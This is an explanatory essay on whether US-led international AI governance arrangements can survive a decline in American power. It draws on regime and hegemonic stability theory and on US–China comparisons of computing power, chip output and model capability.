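# Can US-led international AI governance outlast American predominance?

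## What is a US-led AI governance regime, and what would count as its survival?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer how people build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is domestic, but governments also work together to compare ways of testing powerful models, agree on principles for developers, and coordinate trade in the chips that run the models. The United States is very important to this international work because American companies make many of the leading models and other governments often look to Washington for money, information or enforcement. A US-led AI governance regime is an international arrangement of this kind that the United States founded or steers, and whose other members rely on the United States for at least part of what makes it work.

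By the early 1980s, political scientists were asking whether US-led arrangements for trade and money could outlast American predominance, because the American economy was no longer as far ahead of its allies' economies as it had been after the Second World War. Most of the useful vocabulary for asking the same question about AI governance comes from that debate.

### Regimes

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner 1982) defined international regimes as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" in one area of international relations. In a regime for testing AI models, for example, the principle might be that a dangerous model in one country endangers other countries. The norm that follows would be that a government that discovers such a model should warn the others. A rule might require testing every model above a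 certain size before release, and the decision-making procedure might be a yearly meeting at which members vote on new tests.

A regime does not need a headquarters, and not every act of cooperation is a regime. In *Theories of International Regimes*, Haggard and Simmons (1987) give the example of a package of measures that the advanced industrial states adopted at a 1978 summit in Bonn without an established regime. A one-off deal over a shipment of chips would likewise be cooperation without a regime.

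Haggard and Simmons criticize Krasner's definition because principles shade into norms and norms into rules. They describe a narrower one, under which a regime is a multilateral agreement with explicit instructions for states. The narrow definition would exclude the voluntary guidelines and declarations that make up a good deal of AI governance. The broad definition includes them, but the vaguer a principle is, the easier it is to claim that it survived. Haggard and Simmons make this point about postwar trade. If the norm is only that governments should strike some balance between efficient markets and social stability, it is hard to picture any state abandoning it, so the analyst sees continuity everywhere. It is similarly hard to picture a state abandoning the principle that AI should be safe and beneficial.

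Krasner also stipulates that regimes are more than temporary arrangements that change with every shift in power or interests. Read strictly, this would settle the question of survival by definition, because any arrangement that collapsed with American power would never have been a regime. It is better to judge whether an arrangement is a regime by its current contents and leave open whether it will last. Susan Strange, a sceptic whose view Krasner reports, thought such arrangements were "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceptions of national interest change.

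### Today's AI arrangements

No single regime covers AI. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution or hierarchy. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that this pattern would continue. The complex still has gaps. In October 2026 about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Survival therefore has to be judged separately for each arrangement, and the United States has a different relationship to each.

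- It leads Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips and minerals behind AI. Washington announced it in December 2025, and ten governments signed its San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, as Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) reports.
- It belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which nine countries and the European Union compare methods of testing AI. The full list is in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).
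- It belongs to the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies that agreed principles on AI in 2019.
- It belongs to the G7, whose Hiroshima Process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023.
- It takes part in a dialogue on AI with China, which neither side leads.
- It stood outside the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI when the Carnegie Endowment surveyed the field in March 2024, although it had rejoined UNESCO the previous July.
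- It has no part in leading China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, or the World AI Cooperation Organization that Beijing proposed later.

Declining to adopt a text, as with UNESCO's, is weaker than opposing it. The Chinese projects give Washington the most reason for outright opposition, because they compete with American arrangements for members and influence over the rules.

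These arrangements also differ in how developed they are as regimes. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints part of the San Francisco Declaration. In that part, the signatories share principles about economic security, resolve to set up working groups, and stress cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules. By Krasner's definition, this is a regime with strong principles that so far lacks common rules.

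### Power as a share

A hegemon is a state strong enough, and willing, to set and uphold the main rules among states. Strength here means relative power, which is a state's share of the capabilities that matter rather than the absolute amount it has. That share falls whenever the state's capabilities grow more slowly than the world total. For example, if a leading state has 100 of the world's 200 units of computing power for AI, its share is 50%. If it later has 150 units out of 400, its share has fallen to 37.5%, even though its computing power has grown by half.

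The difference between amount and share affects what a regime's leader can do. Suppose a shared testing laboratory takes 5 units of capability to run. That is 5% of the leader's capability at the start but only 3.3% later, so the leader can support the laboratory more easily. But its threats to cut countries off become weaker, because a country that loses access can now turn to 250 units held by others, up from 100. Relative decline should therefore do more harm to arrangements that rely on denying access than to those that rely on the leader providing resources. This assumes that one supplier's units are as good as another's. If only one country makes an essential part, it can still have considerable leverage with a small share of the total.

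### Decline and withdrawal

A hegemon needs both strength and willingness to support a regime. Leader decline means that the leading state's share of capabilities falls, and leader withdrawal means that it stops supporting the regime. Either can happen without the other, but scholars often conflate them. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a paper on the G7, describes a declining hegemon as "no longer able or willing" to provide such things as liquidity and open markets. Keohane distinguished the two more carefully in *After Hegemony* (1984). He observed that the United States had fewer material advantages than in the 1950s and early 1960s and, equally important, that it had become less willing to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan.

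The financial crisis of 1931 involved both problems. *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988) describes how bank failures spread from Austria to Germany and Britain while no country acted as international lender of last resort, supplying cash in a panic when others would not. In this account, Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe, and the United States and France had not yet recognized their international responsibilities. But Kindleberger attributes the claim of British weakness to the Bank of England, which would have had an obvious reason to plead poverty if it did not want to lend. A government's own explanation of why it stopped helping therefore cannot establish whether it lost the capacity to help or chose to withdraw.

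Evidence of decline is a falling share, measured over years, of computing power, chip production, leading models or national income, along with an argument for why that share matters to the regime in question. Evidence of withdrawal is a record of conduct, such as unpaid contributions, missed meetings, or an order forbidding companies to cooperate. Decline is usually slow and hard to reverse, whereas a government can withdraw and return quickly. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests, CNA reports. The block had force only because American laboratories held models that the British testers wanted to examine, so the United States had withdrawn from a position of strength.

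A declining leader, by contrast, may want its regimes more than ever, since agreed rules can secure some of what it used to secure through strength. Evidence about withdrawal therefore applies only partly to decline. When a strong state withdraws, the remaining members may keep the institution going in the hope that it returns, so a few years of survival are weak evidence that the institution would last if the state could no longer resume its old role. A strong state that has left can also obstruct those who stay, by punishing them or keeping its companies away, and a regime that broke under such pressure might have coped well with a weaker but friendly America.

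### What the leader supplies

The damage from either process depends on what the members were getting from the leader. There are five things to look for.

The most obvious dependency is money. Haggard and Simmons expect most regimes to need at least a small administration to settle disputes, share information or monitor members, and someone has to pay for it. Any rich member could do so, which makes this the easiest dependency to replace.

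Technical knowledge and access to models are harder. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. (The Trump administration has renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence".) Scale keeps the data private so that models cannot learn the answers in advance. This improves the test, but a foreign government without access to the data must trust the American results or write its own questions. Even with excellent questions, it would still need access to a model to test, preferably before the model's release.

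Enforcement means catching and punishing those who break the rules. According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, President Trump ordered a crackdown in November 2026 on companies suspected of illegally passing Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China, the third time that year he had authorised such action. His commerce secretary reportedly opposed it. Partners who rely on American enforcement depend on how such disagreements within one administration are resolved.

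Members hope to gain market or chip access by staying in the regime and fear losing it by leaving. This dependency is the most exposed to relative decline because, as the arithmetic above shows, the access is worth less once others can match the offer.

The last is convening, which covers issuing invitations, hosting the meeting and shaping the agenda. It costs little, and a state doesn't have to be dominant to do it. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and China attended. But a convener must be acceptable to those it invites, and a bigger budget doesn't guarantee that.

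### Five outcomes

A regime is durable if it keeps performing its function and changing its members' behaviour after the conditions at its founding have changed. A regime whose leader weakens or withdraws support can end up in one of five states.

| Outcome | Who now supplies what the leader supplied? | Does the original work go on? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | The old leader on a smaller scale, or the members jointly | Yes, on the same principles |
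| Transfer of leadership | Another state, or a small group, that takes the lead | Yes, on the same principles |
| Hollow institution | Nobody, though the organisation still exists on paper | No |
| Replacement by a rival | The founders of a different institution | Perhaps, but on different principles |
| Dissolution | Nobody, and the arrangement itself ends | No |

Continuity and transfer count as survival. A hollow institution, which researchers also call a "zombie", does not, even if it still holds meetings. A regime does not need an organisation, so it counts as continuity if an organisation closes but its members keep using the tests and giving the warnings that it taught them. People may disagree about whether a given outcome is welcome. Someone who wants governments to catch dangerous models may be content with a transfer of leadership that an American strategist would count as a defeat.

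Real cases will be less tidy than the table, but Krasner's three kinds of change offer some help in classifying them. New rules and procedures under the same principles are a change within a regime, new principles and norms are a change of regime, and a growing gap between the rules and what states do weakens the regime. His example is the protection of diplomats. Spies who pose as embassy staff weaken that regime, but by hiding what they do, they concede that the principle stands. When groups with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they challenged the principle itself. An AI equivalent would be the difference between a government that quietly lets a favoured company skip a test and one that declares such tests illegitimate.

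Haggard and Simmons propose measuring a regime's weakness by compliance, especially when a state's short-term interests conflict with the rules. The standard needs to be this demanding because full attendance at a network whose members only exchange testing methods is poor evidence of strength. It would be much better evidence if a government published a damaging result about its own leading company because the rules required it. Compliance can also decline while a regime's scope expands, and measuring compliance alone would miss the expansion. In the 1970s, governments broke some provisions of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, while they extended the trade regime to new subjects through the codes of the Tokyo Round of negotiations.

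Timing also makes survival hard to judge. In a second article from the same year, *Regimes and the limits of realism*, Krasner noted that regimes may change some time after the power beneath them does. A regime that looks healthy two years after its leader weakened may be durable, or it may not yet have adjusted to the change in power, and there is no rule for how long to wait before deciding. The AI testing network dates from 2024 and Pax Silica from the end of 2025, so their survival so far is not yet good evidence that they are durable.

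## Is American power in AI actually declining relative to others?

America's share of the world economy is shrinking slowly, but there is little evidence so far that its share of AI capability is shrinking. China comes closest to the United States in both. Its economy is larger than America's on one common measure and smaller on another. Its best AI models are some months behind the best American ones, and its stock of AI chips is several times smaller.

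The table compares the two countries. The national income figures come from the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) and from its forecasts, as reported in Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*. The chip and model figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and capabilities and lists much of its national data in *Geopolitics of AI*. The investment figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, as reproduced on the website *US vs China*.

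| Measure | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world GDP at market exchange rates | 2026 (forecast) | 25.7% | 16.7% | Kovalenko |
| Share of world GDP at purchasing power parity | 2025 | 14.6% | 19.6% | IMF |
| Share of AI computing power added since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Yearly output of the leading AI chip designer, in H100 equivalents | 2026 (estimate) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) | Epoch AI |
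| Private investment in AI | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | *US vs China* |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | End of 2025 | 154.0 | 145.3 | Epoch AI |

An H100 equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into a single score.

### The size of the economy

Market exchange rates convert a country's output into dollars without adjusting for local prices. Purchasing power parity makes that adjustment, so a haircut in Chengdu counts as much as the same haircut in Chicago. According to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, North America's share of world GDP is nearly ten percentage points higher at market rates than at purchasing power parity because its prices are high.

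The better measure depends on what a government wants to buy. A state pays for foreign chips and contributions to international secretariats in dollars, so market rates are the better guide to what it can do for its partners abroad. Purchasing power is a better guide to what it can do at home, such as paying engineers or building power stations.

The American share is falling on the second measure. The World Bank put it at 15.5% in 2021, against 18.9% for China. The IMF's series is not identical, but its 14.6% for 2025 suggests a loss of nearly one point in four years. SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* reports the IMF's October 2026 forecasts, which have the American economy growing by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 while the world grows by 3.1% and then 3.4%. At those rates the American share would be about 14.3% in 2027. India is gaining as well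 as China. The same forecasts have India growing by 7% in 2027, while China's growth slows to 4%.

### Computing power and chips

Epoch AI estimates national shares of computing power from customs records and domestic production. The estimates are weakest for China, where so little is public about computing infrastructure that the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's figures as lower bounds.

Smuggling makes China's share of the world's AI computing power harder to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12%. With the highest smuggling estimate, it would be about 17%,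 still far below the US share.

These counts are based on where chips are located, but Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres abroad. Epoch AI notes that current American export controls generally permit this. Chinese developers therefore have access to more computing power than China's share implies, though Washington could restrict some of this access by changing the rules.

The most consistent data series shows American companies gaining share. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

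Chip production is even more lopsided. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about a quarter as many as Nvidia in 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that each has roughly a seventh of the processing power of an Nvidia chip, which puts Huawei's total output of computing power below 4% of Nvidia's. Its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to a processor. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and if it had to use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

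The comparison overstates American strength in one respect, because Nvidia designs its chips in America but doesn't make them there. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* reports an IMF finding that Taiwan and South Korea supplied almost two-thirds of the increase in computing hardware trade. Part of America's strength in chips is thus its influence over manufacturing chokepoints in other countries.

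### The models

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to 2025, Chinese models took an average of seven months to match the capabilities of American models, with a minimum lag of four months and a maximum of 14. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model in its data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 had scored in April. But the uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max ran from about 140 to 153, so it could have been anywhere from well behind o3 to level with the best American models of that December.

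More recent evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks alone. Neither figure directly compares countries, but *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) observed that China's leading laboratories publish their best models more readily than American laboratories do. Whenever the best open model is Chinese, China's lag is no longer than the open-weight lag. The gap between the two countries may therefore have narrowed a little in 2026.

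The lag in months also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's average gap between open and closed models was 8 points. The best models have improved by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's trend since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, yet the lag was four months. Both figures can be right because capability rises in jumps as new models come out. Suppose that in May an open model matches January's best closed model, and a much better closed model comes out the same week. The open model is four months behind by the calendar, but the capability gap is larger than four months of average progress. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth curves fitted to each group of models.

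Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports the best-known figure for near parity, a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, from the 2026 AI Index. The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap without changing how often one model beats another. If the top score is about 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and the better model should win about 56% of the votes. That is close to parity in how much people like a chatbot's answers. It is weaker evidence of parity on long or difficult work, since many of the questions people ask chatbots are too easy to separate the best models.

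### Why the gap in chips is larger than the gap in models

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a country with 10 units would need a little over two years to reach 72. By this rough estimate, China is about two years behind in computing power but only months behind in models.

Part of the explanation is that developers who are behind can spend less than the leaders, because they can read published methods, download open models and skip experiments that have already failed elsewhere. Chips are also needed to run existing models for customers, and here the gap is wide again. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Revenue understates use, since open models are free to download, but a country can have an excellent model and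 still lack the chips to run it for everyone who wants it.

Private investment, by contrast, probably exaggerates the American lead. The 23-to-1 ratio leaves out government money, which matters more in China, and a dollar buys more engineering there.

### What kind of power matters?

Political scientists disagree about how to infer power from figures like these. Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that GDP overstates the power of populous countries, because a state has to spend much of what its people produce on feeding, policing and protecting them. In his view, power comes from the resources left over. Nineteenth-century China, for example, had one of the world's largest economies but lost wars to Britain and Japan.

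Beckley's rough proxy for net resources is GDP multiplied by GDP per person. In the IMF's 2025 figures, China's economy is about a third larger than that of the United States at purchasing power parity. But the United States has 2.3 times China's net resources by this proxy, because China has 17.5% of the world's population and the United States has 4.3%. At market exchange rates, the ratio is nearly ten to one.

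The proxy helps rebut the claim that China must be stronger because its economy is bigger, but it's a weaker guide to power in AI. It estimates the resources a whole country can spare, whereas a government can concentrate its effort on one sector. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States and still matched it in nuclear weapons.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that a multipolar world would need at least three states of roughly equal strength. They found only two candidates, the United States and China, with China weaker than the United States but much stronger than any other country. They accepted that America had lost some of its lead since the 1990s and called the result partial unipolarity. The AI figures fit their claim that there is no third candidate. If the United States has 72% of the computing power and China 10%, all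 other countries together have 18%.

Still, an AI regime can lose influence over its members even in a world that is far from multipolar. A government that dislikes American terms needs only one good alternative supplier. If Chinese models meet its needs, it matters little whether China is America's equal overall.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that spread it through their whole economy, whoever invents it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, with a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in important parts of electronics, yet computers spread more widely through the American economy. If Ding is right, a seven-month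 lead at the frontier matters less than how many firms can put a model to use. He has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, so his theory doesn't automatically favour China.

But diffusion is slower than the dangers that AI testing is meant to catch. A few months' lead may add little to national income but still determine who first has a model that can break into power grids. Ding's measure is therefore useful for judging long-run economic weight, but the frontier matters more to a regime that tests dangerous models before release.

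### The case for Chinese parity

Other evidence besides the Arena scores supports the case for parity. Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index reports that China has 41% of top papers, a lead in robots, and 30 models to America's 50, a much smaller gap than the one in investment. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, and describes a possible future with China at the centre of AI development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper.

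The Huawei finding is weaker than it looks, because Huawei's main competitor, Nvidia, had stopped official exports to China after Washington tightened its controls. Huawei's chips also have poorer software, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

The case for relative American decline is harder to dismiss after 2030. A contributor to the forum thread *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China then has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in both computing power and capability. China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits on chips, while American data centres ran short of electricity. This is speculation, but Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's weakness doesn't contradict it, because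 that forecast mostly stops at 2030. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief affects what Beijing will agree to, even if it is wrong.

### Three paths

On the most gradual path, the United States slowly declines overall but keeps its lead in AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of AI computing power will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, and its figures for other regions leave the United States with about 69%. The decline would first weaken the money and general market access behind a US-led regime, but partners would still want American models and chips as much as before. This is the mildest path for AI governance because money is the easiest dependency for partners to replace.

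A second path is the loss of the AI lead, which could begin with an American decision to export chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so these exports would provide more than three times the processing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

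The effects of the second path depend on which lead the United States loses. If it lost its lead in models, it would have less technical knowledge to offer, and testers could no longer learn what the most capable systems can do from early access to American models alone. They would need access to Chinese laboratories as well. Losing the lead in chips would do more to weaken enforcement and promises of supply, because a country that Washington cut off could buy elsewhere. American funding and the ability to convene meetings would suffer least. Open models already reduce the value of early access somewhat, because a foreign tester that loses access to an American model can download one of similar ability about four months later. That is too late to warn anyone before release but early enough to study the danger.

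On the third path, AI progress enlarges American power. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* reports that AI investment is supporting American growth, although much of the benefit goes abroad because the equipment is imported. For the American share of world income to rise, AI would also have to increase productivity faster in the United States than elsewhere, and the IMF says it isn't yet clear whether that will happen.

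Faster progress would also turn the same time lag into a larger capability gap. A seven-month lag equals about 8 index points when the best models improve by 14 points a year, but only 3.5 when they improve by 6, which is Epoch AI's rate for models without the step-by-step reasoning of recent systems. With a larger gap, partners would depend more on the United States for money, knowledge, chips and enforcement. Its power to convene other governments is less certain to grow, because they might distrust a host that had become so strong. American decline would no longer threaten the regime, but American withdrawal would be more dangerous, because Washington would need its partners less and they would have fewer alternatives to it.

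### Decades and months

Economic power usually shifts over decades. EAC-PM's *The World in PPP* (2026), a study by advisers to India's prime minister, shows China's share of world investment rising from 6.4% in 1992 to almost 30% now. According to Our World in Data, China's GDP passed America's at purchasing power parity in the mid-2010s. Ten years later, China's economy is still smaller at market exchange rates. The shift from Britain to the United States was no faster. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, but the United States did not replace Britain as the leader in world finance until the 1940s.

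Shares of computing power can move much faster, because most of the world's AI chips are new. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of it at the end of the year is less than a year old. If China started that year with 10% of the stock and acquired 30% of everything installed during it, its share would rise to 22%. Chinese factories can't currently supply nearly that many chips, so China would need very large imports, which a single change in American export policy could permit. Governments have years of warning when changes in national income shift power. With AI, one country could be clearly ahead while the members of a new organisation negotiate its rules, but no longer clearly ahead when the rules take effect.

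## Why would a regime need a dominant state?

A fall in American power threatens a regime only if the regime needs one state to be far ahead of the others. According to hegemonic stability theory, open, cooperative international orders need a dominant state and weaken when it declines. The theory took shape in the 1970s, around the time the American-designed system of fixed exchange rates collapsed. Robert Keohane named it in 1980, although he didn't agree with it. In *A Really Big Question*, Cohen (2008) quotes his summary that power structures "dominated by a single country" are the most favourable to strong regimes with precise rules that states obey.

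### Paying for what everyone uses

The economist Charles Kindleberger made the argument first, in a 1973 book on the Great Depression. He thought the slump was so deep and long because no country was stabilizing the world economy. A stabilizer had to keep its market open to imports, lend more abroad when times were bad, and supply short-term cash in a crisis. This can be expensive, and much of the benefit goes to other countries. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needed "a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

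His reason for wanting only one comes from the economics of public goods. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Stability in the world economy is an example, because a country that did nothing to stop a banking panic still gains when the panic ends. Each country would therefore like the others to pay for it. Mancur Olson built on this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) to argue against the common assumption that people with a shared interest will usually act on it.

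Large groups have more trouble cooperating than small ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's observation that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow, because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

Olson allowed for an exception, which he called a privileged group. At least one member of such a group gains so much from the good that it would pay the whole cost itself, even if the others paid nothing. In Kindleberger's argument, the hegemon is that member.

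### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a shared system for testing AI models costs 100 a year and is worth 250 a year to the world, and each state's part of the benefit matches its size. A state with a 50% share gains 125, so it will pay the whole 100 even if nobody else contributes. If its share falls to 35%, it gains only 87.5. Paying for the system alone would now leave it 12.5 worse off, so it stops. Unless other states step in, the world loses 250 a year in benefits to save 100.

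The turning point is at 40%, because 40% of 250 is 100. As the leader's share falls from 50% to 40%, its net gain shrinks steadily, but the testing system runs as well as ever. Below 40%, the leader has no reason to keep paying for the system alone. A gradual decline in the leader's share can therefore make the system fail suddenly, and good performance at 42% is little evidence of how the system will perform at 38%.

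In general, a state will supply a public good alone if its share of the total benefit is worth more than the cost. A change in the total benefit or the cost, as well as in the leader's share, can therefore determine whether a regime survives. If AI became more dangerous and the testing system were worth 400, a state with 35% would gain 140 and keep paying. If the cost of testing instead rose to 150, even a state with 50% would stop.

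The example also assumes that the system is all or nothing, which may be true of a single laboratory but isn't true of a collection of tests. Suppose the same 100 pays for ten separate tests at 10 each. The most useful test is worth 43 to the world, the next is worth 39, and so on in steps of four down to 7, which again adds up to 250. A leader with a 50% share would pay for the six most useful tests, and a leader with 35% would pay for the top four, so a decline in the leader's share would reduce the testing but not end it.

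The United States has 25.7% of world GDP at market exchange rates, which gives a sense of how much damage its decline might do. If its benefit from public goods matched that share, it would supply a good alone whenever the world's benefit was more than about 3.9 times the cost (1 divided by 0.257). If its share fell to 20%, the benefit would have to be more than five times the cost. So after a decline of that size, the only goods it would stop supplying alone are those worth between about 3.9 and five times their cost.

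### Benevolent and coercive hegemons

Kindleberger's hegemon is willing to contribute more than its share. Cohen traces a harsher version of the theory to the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner. In this version the hegemon runs the system in its own interest, sometimes at the expense of others, and may use threats to make them contribute. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) calls the two strands "benevolent" and "coercive".

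The benevolent and coercive accounts of hegemony give different reasons why a regime would fail. A benevolent hegemon in decline stops supporting the regime, while a coercive one may be willing to continue but can no longer make other states comply. Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) describes how the most powerful states create a system that serves their interests and how, as power shifts, rising states try to rewrite the rules in their own favour for as long as they gain more from change than they lose.

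Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, explained how an open economy gives a hegemon leverage. A large, advanced state usually depends on trade for a smaller part of its income than a small state does, and it can move its workers and capital into other industries more easily. It would lose less if trade stopped, so it can credibly threaten to close its market. It can also attract other states by offering access to that market. Krasner thought military force was an inefficient way to change another country's economic policy, and that a hegemon was unlikely to use it on medium-sized states.

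However, openness can weaken the hegemon in the long run by giving potential competitors the knowledge to develop their own industries. In Krasner's view, even a very large state can avoid this only by keeping its technological lead and continually developing new industries. He therefore expected trade to be most open while a hegemon was still rising. The United States faces the same problem when it decides how much AI technology to share with partners who might later compete with it.

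In practice, a hegemon can be both benevolent and coercive. In the worked example, suppose the state with a 35% share makes the others pay 30 of the 100 by threatening to withhold something they want. Its own cost falls to 70, which is less than the 87.5 it gains, so the testing system survives. The others may resent the threat, but they are paying 30 for a benefit worth 162.5. However, a state's threats also become less effective as its share falls, so a declining leader may lose the ability to make others pay at about the time it starts to need their money.

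### Does the theory fit the history of trade?

Krasner tested his version on six periods. He judged how open world trade was by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how far trade was confined to regional blocs. He measured power by comparing leading states' income per person, size of economy, and shares of world trade and investment.

| Period | Position of the leading state | World trade | Does the theory fit? |
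|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain rising | Became more open | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain starting to decline | Became somewhat less open | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain declining further | Became more open | Not well |
| 1919–1939 | United States strongest, but not leading | Became much less open | Not well |
| 1945–1960 | United States dominant | Became more open | Yes |
| 1960 to mid-1970s | United States declining | Became more open in the 1960s, with some new barriers later | Not well |

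The theory fits half of the periods, but it does worse at explaining whether an open order survives its leader's decline. The leader was declining in three periods, and trade became less open in only one of them. Even then the change was modest, and the monetary system centred on London survived. The theory better explains how open orders begin, since both long stretches of increasing openness started under a rising or newly dominant hegemon.

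The interwar period is the hardest case for Krasner to explain, because the United States had the strongest economy but raised its tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930. Yet the same period is Kindleberger's main evidence for the theory. They differ because Kindleberger treated willingness to lead as separate from strength, whereas Krasner expected a state's interests to follow from its strength. Krasner also doubted that the United States was strong enough yet. Its share of world trade in the late 1920s was 26% larger than the next state's, while Britain's in the late nineteenth century had been about twice any other state's.

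Britain had that lead in trade even though its economy in 1860 was about three-quarters the size of America's. This suggests that a country can lead a regime if it has a large share of what the regime governs, so America's share of chips and models may be a better guide to its position in AI governance than its share of world GDP.

Krasner admitted that the historical pattern was "out of phase" with the theory, and he explained the delays by domestic politics. When Britain chose free trade in 1846, it strengthened its exporters and bankers and eventually weakened the farmers who would have supported tariffs. The exporters and bankers then kept Britain open to trade after its power began to fall around 1880. The United States stayed protectionist in the 1920s despite its power, because a century of tariffs had built up industries that wanted protection and congressional committees gave them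 easy access to the decisions. In both countries, policy changed only after a shock such as a depression or a world war.

This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Britain did not finally abandon free trade until 1932, half a century after its power peaked. If a regime can outlive its leader's predominance by 50 years and still count as evidence for the theory, it's unclear what would count against the theory.

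If Krasner is right about domestic politics, American companies that profit from an AI regime and can defend it in Washington would make it more likely to last. A laboratory, for example, might prefer one shared set of tests to dozens of national ones. But Britain's exporters and bankers had more than 30 years of free trade to grow stronger before British power peaked. Companies have had much less time to build their business around AI arrangements that began in 2024 or 2025.

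### Did the hegemon hold things together?

Even where power and openness went together, the hegemon may not have been responsible for the openness. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, argued that Britain generally did not behave as the theory implies, and proposed that a political business cycle explained changes in tariffs instead. In one history of British commercial policy, he found only one clear case of Britain linking trade to another issue. In 1836, Britain suggested to Portugal that higher tariffs might make Britain "extremely indifferent" to Portuguese security, but Portugal raised its tariffs anyway.

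Krasner's evidence of British coercion is stronger outside Europe than within it. Britain forced India into the international economy and intervened often in Latin America. His main European example is the 1860 trade treaty with France, which Louis Napoleon signed mostly for good relations with Britain. Perhaps Britain could coerce weak countries but had to persuade stronger ones. The members of today's AI testing network include rich countries with capable governments, so Britain's experience in Europe is the closer parallel.

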